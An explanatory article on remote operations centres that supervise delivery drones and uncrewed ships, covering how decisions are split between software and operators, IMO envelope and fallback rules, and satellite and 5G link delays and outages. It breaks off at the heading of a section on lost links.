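# Ground operations centres and the remote supervision of automated aircraft and ships

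## What ground operations centres do and how their role is growing

A ground operations centre is a control room on land from which people supervise or control automated aircraft and ships. Drone delivery companies and firms that survey the seabed with uncrewed vessels run such centres, and a few cargo ship operators have begun to move part of their crews into them. In shipping, they are usually called remote operations centres (ROCs), the term used by the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for ships. The qualified people who work there are called remote operators. At first they planned and monitored, but they increasingly also make decisions that a crew on board used to make, often for several aircraft or ships at once.

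### A shift at a drone delivery centre

By December 2022 Wing, the drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had two US centres, one in Palo Alto, California, and one in the Dallas-Fort Worth area. DroneDJ's *Wing offers a peek of its drone delivery remote command centers* (2022) describes a working day there. A pilot in command, who has final authority over a flight and responsibility for it, opens the centre and runs a series of checks on the drones before shops and restaurants start sending orders, then spends most of the remaining time watching the drones.

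Wing's head of flight operations, Mark Blanks, explains in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery* that the pilots have no joystick or camera feed. Software plans each route, the aircraft fly it, and the system checks itself for faults and flags them. The pilot monitors the missions, the weather, other air traffic and the state of the whole system on screens. The pilot also responds to alerts, can have flights altered, and can send a ground worker to a drone that has landed badly on its charging pad. After the last drone of the shift lands, the pilot hands over to a colleague, who may be in another state.

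US rules ordinarily allow a remote pilot to fly only one small drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) lifts that limit for Wing, a drone delivery company. Wing now makes thousands of deliveries a day in six cities and has made more than 1 million in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Walmart delivery drones are set to touch down in Los Angeles* (2026). Its smaller drone weighs 11 pounds (5 kg), which helps explain why regulators have let the number of aircraft per pilot rise first in drone delivery.

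A centre for ships works more like a ship's bridge. OMS Group, whose survey unit maps routes for subsea cables, opened one in Singapore in September 2026. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) describes certified master mariners (officers qualified to command a ship) piloting the uncrewed vessels, alongside survey specialists who check the data as it arrives. Someone is on watch at all times. Operators who follow the UK guidance note *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* overlap their watches so that the outgoing operator has time to brief the next one.

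### Remote control, supervisory control and autonomy

Under remote control, a person on land steers the craft continuously over a data link. Under supervisory control, that person sets goals and limits for the automation, monitors it and steps in when needed. A craft operates autonomously when it completes its task and deals with whatever it meets on the way without anyone stepping in. For example, *Autonomous sailing robot completes Atlantic crossing after 127 days* (Mason, 2026) reports that a 1.2-metre boat made the crossing with no human intervention.

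Working craft usually combine automation with remote control. DeepOcean, a subsea contractor, launches underwater robots from an uncrewed vessel that it runs from Haugesund in Norway. The magazine Offshore reports that the launch is a single automated sequence, after which operators ashore control the work on the seabed. An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard, but people ashore, software or both may make the decisions.

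Whoever makes the decisions needs situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, an operator perceives a fishing boat by seeing its echo on the radar, understands the situation by realising that the boat is hauling nets and cannot easily get out of the way, and anticipates by working out that the two courses will cross in six minutes. An operator ashore has to do this with only what the sensors pick up and the link transmits, without the window, hull motion and engine sound that help an officer on the bridge. Supervisory control makes this harder because a person who has only been glancing at a ship must build that awareness at the moment when something goes wrong.

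### Four steps of growing responsibility

The oldest task is to set the mission's route and limits before departure. These limits form the operational envelope, the stated conditions (wind, sea state, distance from shore) in which the whole craft may operate. A pilot using drones from the US maker Skydio can start up to four pre-programmed inspections at once, at one site or several, according to Skydio's *The BVLOS revolution continues* (2026). BVLOS means flight beyond the operator's visual line of sight. Wing already uses software to plan routes. Ocean Infinity, which surveys the seabed with robotic ships, uses experienced mariners ashore to plan missions, according to *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, a MarineLink article by the company's Carsten Haagensen.

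Once the craft is under way, the centre monitors it and approves changes. Much of the skill lies in deciding what to filter out before it reaches the operator. Titan Protection (2026), a security company in Kansas, has each pilot oversee up to four patrol drones. Its software filters out wildlife, weather and moving vegetation, and passes on only incidents involving people or vehicles for human review. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, reports that three ships now sail without a chief engineer on board because one chief engineer oversees all three from a remote operations centre. Neither source reports how often the operator rejects what the automation has done or proposed, which would be good evidence of how real the approval is.

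An operator has more to do in a takeover, when a person takes control from the automation. At Wing, a takeover starts with an alert. Flytrex, a food delivery company that flies in the Dallas area, gives its pilots a weeks-long FAA-approved course so that they can take over a drone if necessary, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a profile in MIT Technology Review. For ships, Krogness describes a system from the Norwegian manufacturer Kongsberg Maritime. Normally, the crew ashore sees only the most critical information from each vessel. When a ship has a problem, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to show the full picture of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, another crew ashore takes over responsibility for some of them.

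The last step is deciding what to do in an emergency. Trevor Wischnewsky, a Flytrex pilot who supervises up to ten drones, told MIT Technology Review about intervening to bring a drone back when the wind rose suddenly, seconds after takeoff. Manna, an Irish competitor, keeps harder and faster decisions out of the centre. People on the ground supervise its drones, but its founder Bobby Healy says in KIRO 7's *Drone delivery sees AI take to the skies* (2026) that nothing related to safety should ever leave the aircraft and depend on a network, "because networks can never be reliable".

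Remote operators have more time to respond on ships than on aircraft, and regulators include emergency response in their job. The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Roles and Functions Descriptor* (2025) assigns the response to system failures, emergencies and security incidents to operators at the "operational" level. An operator at the "management" level coordinates the response and may serve as master, the person in command, with overriding authority over the ship. The training list for support staff in Maritime UK's industry code (2023) includes loss of steering, a dragging anchor, collision, fire, flooding and a piracy attack. With nobody on board, an operator can respond to most of these only by using the equipment built into the ship or by putting it into a fallback state, a condition planned in advance such as holding position or anchoring.

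The steps have advanced unevenly. In late 2026 they stand roughly as follows.

| Task of the people on land | Aircraft | Ships |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the route and limits | Routine for delivery, inspection and security drones | Routine for uncrewed survey vessels |
| Monitoring and approving changes | Routine, often several drones to one pilot | Routine for survey vessels; on three ships, routine for the chief engineer's work |
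| Taking over after an alert | Routine for small drones | In use on survey vessels; demonstrated for a fleet under one crew |
| Deciding in an emergency | In use for simple cases such as recalling a small drone | Part of the job on uncrewed vessels; for cargo ships with no crew aboard, still awaiting approval |

Larger craft are at an earlier stage. According to dpa-AFX's *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026), in November 2026 the FAA authorised the company Skyways to fly an autonomous aircraft from the Louisiana coast to a Shell platform in the Gulf, a first of its kind. The flight was to include a pipeline inspection on the way and a simulated delivery at the end. A project in Singapore is still only a plan. The port authority and the terminal operator PSA have asked companies for proposals to move containers between terminals on autonomous vessels watched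 from a remote operations centre, with bids due in July 2026, according to MarineLink's *MPA, PSA Singapore Invite Proposals for Autonomous Container Feeder Vessel Solutions*.

Even routine drone flights in the United States depend on case-by-case permission. A delivery company needs an air carrier certificate and an exemption or waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*. Part 108, the general rule meant to replace this case-by-case system, was still under federal review on 3 December, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

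### Where the model came from

Airlines have long run flights partly from the ground. In an airline's operations control centre, dispatchers plan routes and fuel, track flights and warn crews of weather ahead, while the pilots on board fly the aircraft.

The US Air Force splits the work of flying military drones between two crews. A launch and recovery crew near the runway handles take-off and landing over a direct radio link, as Air Force Reserve Command describes for the MQ-1B and MQ-9, and a crew far away flies the mission in between. As coordination became a job in itself, the service opened a centre in Nevada in October 2017 to synchronise flying, maintenance and communications across 16 bases. This followed nearly two decades of continuous combat use of drones, according to Creech Air Force Base's *New Operations Center in RPA enterprise*.

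Offshore companies moved specialists' work ashore before they moved control of the ships. The specialists on board already worked through screens, steering underwater robots or checking sonar data, so they could do the same work from anywhere. DeepOcean ran its first remote subsea campaign in 2018, according to Offshore's *ROV operations advancing through remote execution and newbuild investment*.

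### Ship centres at work

Ocean Infinity has the largest fleet. It launched its Armada programme in 2020 and completed the fourteenth and last vessel in December 2025, according to PortNews' *Singapore launches near-miss and port command systems*. Many of its survey operations still have a small crew on board, while staff on shore handle the robots, watch for marine mammals and process the data. Haagensen says that in the company's coastal surveillance work in the Middle East, the vessels may have nobody aboard and a small team on land oversees several at once. A Singapore minister said in CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* that Armada was the first fleet in the industry to receive a statement of compliance for remote operations from DNV, which checks ships against technical standards. Singapore's port authority nevertheless wants trials in its own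 crowded waters, and agreed on them with the company in August 2026. The OMS centre has also passed an inspection against a recommended practice of the International Marine Contractors Association.

Two vessels in Norway show how remote supervision differs between trades. Reach Remote 1, which is 24 metres long and has no crew, maps and inspects the seabed. Marit is an all-electric cargo ship built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew. While it awaits final approval, it carries two people who can take control. In late May 2026, the research project SEAMLESS demonstrated in the same fjord that one centre could manage several vessels as a fleet. Krogness reports that the partners plan to move the navigator ashore next, then the captain.

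Nearly all of this information comes from the companies and their partners, so it is weak evidence of how safely they operate, though good evidence of what they do. Forecasts also call for caution. Healy expects the leading drone companies to make about 10 million deliveries combined in 2026, which looks high because Wing, one of the four companies Healy names, had only just passed 1 million in total by late November. An Amazon delivery drone hit a wire in Michigan that same week, the Los Angeles Times reported.

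### Why companies move people ashore

Moving a watchkeeper to land does not in itself save a watchkeeper. Somebody must be on duty day and night wherever the desk stands. What the owner saves at first is everything that keeps people alive and comfortable at sea, and on a survey vessel that can be most of the ship. Reach Remote 1 does work that used to take a large offshore vessel, with 90% lower emissions and 75% less crew, by Krogness's figures. DeepOcean supervised an underwater job at a Norwegian gas and oil field from Haugesund in one 12-hour shift; a supervisor and an engineer would normally have gone offshore for 14 days. (A ship was still on site, running a second robot.)

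A cargo ship cannot shrink in this way, because it has to carry the cargo. Håvard Nordahl of the research institute SINTEF Ocean says in Krogness's article that the ships must therefore become independent enough for one crew to oversee several. Drone companies also want each pilot to oversee several aircraft. Titan Protection claims that its drones cut costs by up to 60% compared with guards, and it expects to save more by giving each pilot four drones. Skydio tells police forces that staffing is the first obstacle to growth. Las Vegas police received permission for four drones per pilot in September 2025, and a dozen more agencies followed in 2026.

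Shipping also has trouble finding officers. A 2021 industry report forecast a shortfall of about 89,000 by 2026, a figure employers often cite. Shore work suits people with families, and Nordahl points out that someone who uses a wheelchair can work on a bridge on land. Working ashore also removes the risk of drowning at sea, which Haagensen presents as the obvious gain in defence work and hazardous waters.

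### Responsibility without the means to use it

The main worry is that ground staff may take on responsibility faster than they gain the ability to exercise it. Cost pressure pushes operators to assign more craft to each person, and this is happening faster than even the people driving it expected. In 2019 Flytrex had one person for each drone in the air. Its chief executive, Yariv Bash, told Mims (2019), a Wall Street Journal columnist, that one person would eventually manage a dozen, but that for at least another decade a human would have to pay attention to each drone throughout its flight. Seven years later a Flytrex pilot watches up to ten drones at once, and with ten, an even split allows six minutes of attention per drone per hour.

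Better software may well justify the change. Flytrex and another operator now coordinate nearly 10,000 overlapping flights a month through an automated traffic service, according to sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), and no pilot could do that by watching. But if the software handles the routine problems, the ones that reach a person will be unusual, and that person's attention will have been elsewhere. Marine Technology News' *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* raises the same concern about ships: operators need to understand what several vessels are doing and be able to take over any of them, without being overwhelmed by data.

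The problems caused by distance are harder to solve through engineering. Haagensen, who has good reason to promote the model, says it is more demanding than ordinary seafaring because nobody can walk down to the engine room and recovery from a fault has to be designed in advance. The Dutch research institute MARIN studied remote navigation of inland vessels, found 11 key areas of risk, and concluded that safe use is not yet feasible without significant safeguards. Its critical concern was a total loss of the data connection, which would leave the operator responsible for a ship they could not control.

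Britain and Norway have started with different shore-based roles. The British qualification scheme already provides for a master ashore but does not yet cover engineers. On the Norwegian ships, the engineer's job moved ashore first, and the captain's will be the last to move.

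## How decisions are divided between software, the centre and people on board

It is hard to tell from a job title who makes which decision. A pilot at Wing, for example, has final authority over flights that software plans and flies. Designers therefore divide the work into tasks much smaller than a job. They also decide in advance what the craft will do if one of those tasks fails, because there may be no time to discuss it when that happens.

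### The parts of a decision

For ships, the international reference is IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, in effect since 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions. The code is non-mandatory, but flag states (the countries where ships are registered) can apply its recommendations when they approve a ship. IMO divides control into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. An agent, either a person or software, performs or supervises each of these.

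In the earlier example, a fishing boat is hauling nets ahead of a ship. The radar detects the boat, software predicts that the courses will cross, a remote operator decides to turn to starboard, and the autopilot moves the rudder. The operator only makes the decision. On another ship, software might make that decision too, while the operator watches. If there is a small crew, a sailor might supply the most useful information by looking out of the window and seeing the nets. Calling a whole ship "semi-autonomous" doesn't specify which of these tasks software, the remote operator and the crew each perform.

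For each function, IMO asks designers to record whether it is autonomous or remotely operated, which agent performs it, who supervises it, and whether each agent is on board or ashore. The ship's official record has a table for this, with separate entries for each phase of the voyage, because a division of tasks that works in open water may not work in a harbour. A separate task allocation summary covers normal, abnormal and emergency situations. It should let the flag state judge the workload of the people involved, since a division that looks reasonable for each function can still give one operator several urgent tasks at once.

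Designers divide decisions mostly according to their risk assessment, which depends partly on what software can predict. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, argued that engineers can model obstacles, weather and visibility, but generally cannot know what the person steering another ship will do in a complicated situation. They contrasted ships with cars, whose makers want to remove the driver altogether. A large ship justifies the cost of a control room, and it usually moves slowly enough for someone to step in. IMO advises against giving remote operators any task they cannot perform safely from the centre, so some work may remain for people on board.

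Sharing control with a crew has its own hazards. Park and Kim (2025), in *STPA analysis for safe operation of maritime autonomous surface ship*, looked for commands that could lead to an accident even if no equipment had broken. In one of their scenarios, a remote operator causes a collision by overriding a correct manoeuvre by the crew. In another, the crew causes a collision by cancelling an emergency stop. As a safeguard, IMO says that only one location should have control at any time, and that displays on the ship and at the centre should clearly show which one.

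### From fleet instructions to direct control

The division also shifts during a voyage as the operator steps in or back out. According to *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025), the technical specification ISO/TS 23860, a vocabulary for autonomous ships, names four ways of working at a remote operations centre. In strategic control, the operator gives instructions to a whole fleet, such as a plan for saving fuel under certain conditions. In tactical control, the operator influences the automation's decisions on one ship, for example about its route or speed, while the automation continues to steer. In direct control, the operator overrides the automation and works the ship's functions from shore, perhaps in a lock or at a berth where the automation has reached its limits. In monitoring, the operator observes the ship,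 its automation and its surroundings to catch anything unusual.

Neurohr and colleagues give the example of a ship entering a harbour with an awkward layout. The automation brings the ship in, and a crew on board can take over some nautical and technical tasks. The operator ashore either adjusts the automation's decisions or takes direct control of individual functions, so a single arrival can involve every mode except strategic control. Wing's pilots never take direct control. In the ISO terms, they monitor flights and exercise tactical control when they have one altered.

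These modes describe what the operator is doing, whereas IMO's similar phrase "modes of operation" describes whether a function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether people are on board. Park and Kim, who worked from a 2025 draft of the Code, list "operator control modes" among its concepts, but the adopted version has no such term. A centre that trains its staff in the ISO modes has to work out for itself how they correspond to the Code's table of functions.

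### From a failed system to a contingency plan

Each automated system on a ship has its own operational design domain, the conditions under which it can work as intended. For a collision-avoidance camera, these might include a minimum visibility and a maximum amount of spray on the lens. IMO also asks designers to document foreseeable malfunctions and to build systems that can detect whether they are still within their domain. When a critical system leaves its domain, or is about to, the operator should receive an alert.

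Leaving the domain does not by itself interrupt the voyage. If the ship as a whole can still work within its operational envelope, it is in a degraded state and carries on. IMO counts degraded states as normal operation for deciding how many people a ship and its centre need.

The envelope covers the whole ship, including its functions, area, data coverage, traffic and weather limits, and how people and software share the tasks. Rødseth and colleagues proposed it because the operational design domain, an idea from the car industry, leaves out people's duties. Lloyd's Register, which sets technical standards for ships, likewise describes the envelope as extending the domain to include the division of tasks. A ship can therefore leave its envelope with every machine in working order, for example if the only qualified operator falls ill, so remote operators should be able to tell when conditions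 at the centre, as well as on the ship, have moved outside the envelope.

Rødseth and colleagues originally proposed an envelope that named no particular place, so that an owner could move a ship to similar waters without a costly new approval. IMO did not adopt this part of the proposal and included the area in its Code. All but one of the guidelines that Rødseth and colleagues studied also made the area part of the approval. This is less convenient for owners, but it requires somebody to look at the local hazards.

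When a ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state. The ship's record lists each fallback state with its entry conditions and planned response, and gives the order in which to use the states if there are several. The response has to cover getting into the state, staying there safely and recovering from it. Being in a fallback state should not create an intolerable risk, so stopping may not be good enough, for example if the ship stops across a busy channel. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) makes the same distinction for remotely driven road vehicles, where a stationary vehicle is not in a safe state if the remaining risk is above the accepted level.

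If the situation goes beyond what the fallback state can handle, people activate a contingency plan. The ship should also raise an alert if it has left its envelope and cannot reach a fallback state, a condition IMO calls an "unsafe state".

The Code's wording is inconsistent. One passage on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that keeps running at reduced performance after a failure, which sounds like a degraded state under the Code's own definitions. Operators need to know which is meant, because a degraded ship continues its voyage while a ship in fallback has to stay safe until it can resume.

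### What the master has to approve

None of these steps requires a person's consent at the moment it happens. IMO calls for consent only to the voyage plan. The navigation system should not be able to use a plan, or any change to it, until the master has verified and approved it, even when software has drawn up the plan.

Under the provisions on avoiding collisions and groundings, the system has to follow the international collision regulations, act in good time and avoid creating another dangerous situation, but it does not need such approval before acting. This is probably because a master can study a plan for an hour before departure, whereas waiting for approval of an evasive turn could itself cause a collision. The master can still intervene, and the means of overriding the system should be simple, independent of the system and immediate. In effect, the master consents to the plan but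 has only a veto over evasive action, which is of little use if the master is not watching.

Ordinary steering falls between the two. The system should keep the ship within preset limits on either side of the planned route, and alert the master when circumstances call for a departure from the plan. IMO does not specify how these provisions apply together when a ship has to cross those limits to avoid a collision. Narrower limits give the software less freedom and produce more alerts, so whoever sets them also decides how often the master gets involved.

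Even approval of the voyage plan may not always be required. It is one of the Code's "expected performances", and a flag state can agree to waive the chapters that contain them, depending on how the ship will operate.

### A camera failure in fog

In an invented example, an uncrewed coastal cargo ship carries radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) and cameras, some of them thermal. An operator ashore monitors it. The designer has decided that if the cameras fail, the ship may continue only while visibility is at least 2 nautical miles (3.7 km).

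| What happens | Condition of the ship | What the software does | What people ashore do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility is 5 miles and everything works | Normal operation | Detects and avoids other traffic | The operator monitors |
| The cameras fail | Degraded state: the cameras are outside their operational design domain, but the ship is within its envelope | Raises an alert, slows the ship and relies on radar and lidar | The operator watches this ship more closely |
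| Fog reduces visibility to less than 3 miles | Still degraded, and close to the limit | Asks the operator for help | The operator lowers the speed further or takes direct control |
| Visibility drops below 2 miles | Outside the envelope, so the ship enters a fallback state | Takes the ship out of the channel, anchors it and notifies the operator | The operator checks that the anchor is holding |
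| The anchor drags and the ship drifts back towards the channel | Beyond the fallback state | Sounds an alarm | The master activates the contingency plan, warns other ships and calls a tug |

The two visibility figures come from *MASS operations in port calls* (Braga and Fjørtoft, 2025), which divides a ship's condition into four states. Its formulas require more than 3 miles of visibility in normal operation and more than 2 in the first warning state. The numbers only illustrate the method and are not entirely consistent, because the wind limit becomes stricter in the warning state, from 10 knots to 8, while the visibility limit becomes looser. The order of events is more useful. The ship first asks for assistance, then calls for direct control, and normally falls back when the operator has not responded in time or cannot take over. Rødseth and colleagues point out that this works only if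 the automation can keep the ship safe for longer than the operator needs to respond.

The ship could manage a camera fault or fog alone, but together they remove several sources of information. According to *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (Arnaoot, 2025), fog can scatter or absorb the lidar's laser beams, and radar may miss a small wooden boat. A thermal camera might have found that boat. A second lidar would not help much, since the same fog would affect both. IMO therefore asks designers to plan for foreseeable events that affect several systems together. In the example, the ship anchors because the designer set a stricter visibility limit for a ship without cameras. If there had been separate limits for camera faults and fog but none for the combination, the ship would have stayed in a degraded state and kept going when it should have been at anchor.

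The software may also mishandle the steps themselves. Park and Kim identified 31 unsafe control actions for ships in a degraded state. In one, the ship does not activate its backup sensors when the main ones fail. In another, it switches erratically between sensors and gets conflicting readings. In a third, it updates its navigation decisions too late after the sensor data return and does not react to an approaching vessel. In the example, this danger would arise as the fog lifts and the ship gets under way again. Park and Kim derived 92 accident and loss scenarios from these actions, using expert workshops, the literature and past incidents, and a few appear twice, so the total does not indicate how likely any of them is.

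### The same steps on a drone

A drone can go through a similar sequence in a minute or two. Imagine one that is carrying a meal to a suburban garden when the gusts there exceed its limit for lowering a package. Its designer has set the rules beforehand. The drone holds its position for up to a minute in case the wind eases. If it does not, the drone diverts to an alternative landing site, and if the battery is too low for that, it lands at the nearest spot that its map marks as clear. Software picks the response from the wind, the battery level and the position, and the pilot sees on a screen which one it has picked. (Losing the data link can trigger the same kinds of response.)

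A drone differs from a ship mainly in how long its energy lets it wait. A ship can stay at anchor for days until fog clears, but a hovering drone drains its battery and has fewer options as time passes. This favours leaving the choice to software on board the aircraft, as Manna does, though Flytrex leaves more to its pilots. A drone is not necessarily safe on the ground either, since one that comes down on a road is a hazard to drivers.

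### Situations nobody listed

People set every limit in these examples in advance. Whether this is a serious weakness depends largely on whether an unforeseen event changes something the craft measures.

Software can often handle events its designer did not foresee. Suppose that smoke from a burning warehouse, rather than fog, reduces visibility around the coastal ship. The designer never thought of smoke, but the ship still anchors as planned because the software responds to the visibility reading, whatever the cause. Limits that describe effects will therefore cover more unforeseen events than a list of causes. Arnaoot applies the same principle to the software itself, in a design intended first for a small boat. A simple second controller checks the main one. If the main controller stops sending data on time or gives orders that look dangerous, the backup cuts power to it and steers for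 the nearest safe point. The backup can do this without identifying why the main controller failed, but somebody must also define "dangerous" in advance.

A planned response can also be wrong for the circumstances. The anchorage in the example might be full of yachts sheltering from the same fog. IMO wants people to follow contingency plans in an emergency but adjust them as needed, whereas a fallback response should be predefined and testable. An operator who can see that the anchorage is full therefore has to notice what the ship is about to do and override it.

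The most worrying events cross no limit, so the ship is formally still in normal operation and no alert sounds. Floating nets may give no radar echo, and people waving from a small boat may need help, while the wind, the visibility and every system on the ship remain within bounds. A person might notice, but the arrangement gives them little reason to look. IMO acknowledges that operation without any human interaction has limitations. It asks that crew and remote operators always be ready to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task", but nobody can promise that for unforeseen events.

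Better analysis beforehand will reduce the number of surprises but cannot eliminate them. Park and Kim concede that their method is weak at finding "unknown unknowns", because it starts from hazards and control structures that the analysts have already defined. They add that data from ships in operation are extremely scarce. IMO asks for tests with incorrect and unexpected inputs before approval. If the original assumptions no longer hold in service, it also asks for a new risk assessment of whatever has changed. AI that can interpret unfamiliar scenes may catch some of the remaining cases.

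The lessons one centre learns from difficult experience would be more valuable if others could use them. Neurohr and colleagues propose a database that would make hazards identified in the assessment of one ship and its centre available for the certification of the next. When they published the idea in 2025, they had not yet carried out the first full assessment to fill it.

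## The communications link and what happens when it fails

The coastal ship in the fog could send its operator a request for help only because its data link was working. Such a link can fail completely, become too slow for the task, or carry false data while appearing to work.

### From the console to the rudder and back

Suppose an operator orders a turn to starboard. The console converts the order into a short message and adds a digital signature that proves where it came from. The message goes by cable to a ground station, up to a satellite and down to an antenna on the ship. Near the coast, a mobile phone mast can replace the satellite. A computer on board checks the signature, makes sure the order is within the ship's limits, and moves the rudder.

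The video coming back contains far more data. An uncompressed high-definition camera produces about 1,500 megabits per second. Software on the ship cuts this to perhaps 5, mainly by sending only what has changed since the previous frame. A computer at the centre rebuilds the frames, often holding a few back so that late data do not make the video stutter. The operator therefore always sees events slightly after they happen.

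Engineers judge a link by its latency, bandwidth, integrity and availability. Latency is the delay between sending and arrival, and bandwidth is the amount of data the link can carry per second. Integrity means that data arrive complete and unaltered, from an authorised sender. Availability is the share of time the link works well enough for the task.

### How much delay each task allows

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator, at a height of 35,786 km. A signal relayed through it travels at least 71,572 km up and back down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. An operator's command and the returning picture of its effect each make this trip, so the operator sees the result at least 0.48 seconds after sending the command, a delay that better equipment cannot reduce. Computer processing adds to this time.

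Starlink's low-orbit satellites fly at roughly 550 km, and the trip up and down takes about 4 milliseconds, but the rest of the network adds more delay than the distance does. Zhao, Malekinasab and Pan (2026), in *A First Look at Starlink Maritime on Cruise Ships*, measured median round trips of 18 to 21 milliseconds between the terminals on two ships and Starlink's gateways on land. From a passenger cabin the median was about 27 milliseconds, and on the larger ship one round trip in twenty took more than 110 milliseconds. Remote operators would not use the passengers' Wi-Fi to steer a ship, but these measurements show that a badly designed onboard network can add more delay than the satellites.

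Mobile networks perform about as well as Starlink where they have coverage. *FjordLink* (Denizer, Dohse and Landsiedel, 2025) compared Starlink with 5G on a research vessel in coastal waters. Both had median round-trip times below 50 milliseconds, though Starlink's slowest 1% of round trips were faster than 5G's.

The delay also depends on the route the signal takes over land. *Starlink in Northern Europe* (2025) reports a median round trip of 85 milliseconds between a Starlink terminal in Oulu, Finland, and a server in Helsinki, compared with 15 over a land connection. When the route was traced in July 2024, the traffic was going through ground stations in Germany or Belgium. Starlink may have changed the route since, but a centre still has to measure the delay all the way to its own building.

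The table below adds 0.2 seconds for the camera, compression and display. This is an assumption, since video systems vary widely.

| Link | Round trip | Total with video | Ship at 12 knots travels | Drone at 25 metres per second travels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geostationary satellite, distance alone | 0.48 s | 0.68 s | 4 m | 17 m |
| Starlink with a detour on land | 0.085 s | 0.29 s | 2 m | 7 m |
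| Starlink or 5G near the coast | Under 0.05 s | Under 0.25 s | Under 2 m | About 6 m |

Any of these delays is acceptable for monitoring, setting a route or approving a change. An operator can also steer a large ship in open water with a delay of 0.68 seconds, because the ship takes much longer than that to respond to its rudder. Bringing it alongside a quay in gusty wind requires one of the faster links.

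Landing an aircraft by hand over a geostationary link is dangerous because of the delay. The pilot corrects for a gust, sees nothing happen, corrects again, and then gets both corrections at once. This helps explain why the US Air Force uses separate launch and recovery crews. A faster link allows slow manual flying well clear of obstacles, but a drone at full speed with a wire 5 metres ahead will still hit the wire before it appears on the pilot's screen. The link delay does not include the operator's own reaction time, which is usually longer.

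### Short interruptions and long ones

Denizer and colleagues measured average upload speeds above 35 megabits per second, enough for seven cameras at 5 megabits per second each. But speeds can fall below the average, and craft in the same area may have to share capacity. When the US Navy tested several uncrewed boats and aircraft together in California in April 2025, Starlink had trouble handling the amount of data. Jeans (2026) cites a Navy safety report for this in the Reuters article *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*. In the same report, the Navy also blamed radios and a network system from two other suppliers.

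Zhao and colleagues found that most outages on the two cruise ships lasted about a second or less. The terminals on the smaller ship, the Silver Muse, recorded 364 outages in 132 hours, or one every 22 minutes, and the larger ship's recorded 44 in 84 hours. An outage at one terminal need not interrupt the connection, because both ships carried several. Some outages last longer because a Starlink terminal that loses its satellite may have to wait until the next time terminals change satellites. They do this every 15 seconds, at 12, 27, 42 and 57 seconds past each minute, according to *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (2026).

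The connection was worse in port than on the open sea. Most of the outages caused by obstructions happened while the Silver Muse was next to a bridge in Dubrovnik, which probably blocked part of the sky. This is awkward for remote control because a ship has the least room for error in port. While the ship was tied up in Bari, Starlink moved its connection from Sofia to Milan. That changed the ship's internet address, so control software has to identify a ship by something more permanent.

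Long outages are rarer and far more dangerous. Jeans reports that a global Starlink failure in August 2025 cut the connection to two dozen uncrewed Navy vessels off the California coast, which left them adrift and stopped the test for almost an hour. Intermittent connection problems with no clear cause had disrupted another series of tests in the preceding weeks.

An availability percentage is a poor guide to this risk. If each of the Silver Muse's outages had lasted one second and cut the whole connection, the link would have been available 99.92% of the time. A link that fails once a year for an hour has a better figure, 99.99%, but that one failure can leave a whole fleet out of contact for the hour. Operators need to set a maximum outage length as well as a percentage, and to know how many craft one failure can cut off.

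### The rules for ships and aircraft

Under chapter 17 of the MASS Code, the connection should keep its full capacity after a single failure "in the system". A second Starlink antenna would make up for a broken one but would not have helped the Navy. IMO does not specify whether the system includes the satellite company's network. If a flag state decides that it does, the ship needs two independent networks, each with full capacity.

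Bad weather or several failures at once can still reduce capacity, so the ship's plan should rank its data in advance to ensure that the most important data get through. A sensible ranking might put orders and alarms first, then radar and position, then video, then maintenance data. The centre should monitor the connection against stated requirements, which can differ between a harbour and the open sea, and the ship should enter a fallback state if necessary. The chapter contains no figures for delay, capacity or outages, so each owner must propose them and each flag state must judge them.

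Aviation has more detailed rules. The standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, bind member states unless they formally declare a difference. ICAO's *Annex 10, Volume VI* (2021), which became applicable on 26 November 2026, covers the command and control link of remotely piloted aircraft. It ranks the link's messages, with flight control first, then urgent messages for avoiding other aircraft, then air traffic control, including distress calls. The pilot must be able to see the link's quality in real time, and must get an alert if that quality falls below the required level or if the monitoring system fails.

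ICAO distinguishes an interruption of the C2 link from a lost link. During an interruption, the pilot cannot manage the flight properly. If it lasts longer than a set limit, the "lost C2 Link decision time", the aircraft enters the lost-link state and follows its lost-link procedure. The limit depends on the airspace, and ICAO does not give a figure in seconds.

*Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026) describes ICAO's work on link standards from the viewpoint of the international air traffic controllers' federation, IFATCA. ICAO has not yet published performance values for links but has agreed to do so, starting with specific cases such as flights over the high seas. It is also checking whether the present minimum distances between aircraft allow for link delay, which makes controllers wait longer for a turn they have ordered.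 Diotalevi warns that the distances may have to increase, especially around airports. ICAO's technical commission has recommended postponing the operating rules for these aircraft to November 2030, so the link standards may apply years before the rules they were meant to support.

ICAO wrote this framework for international flights, but small delivery drones mostly follow national rules. In the United States, a proposal accompanying Part 108 would have the FAA oversee companies that supply automated data services to drone operators, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS.

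### A lost link, second by second

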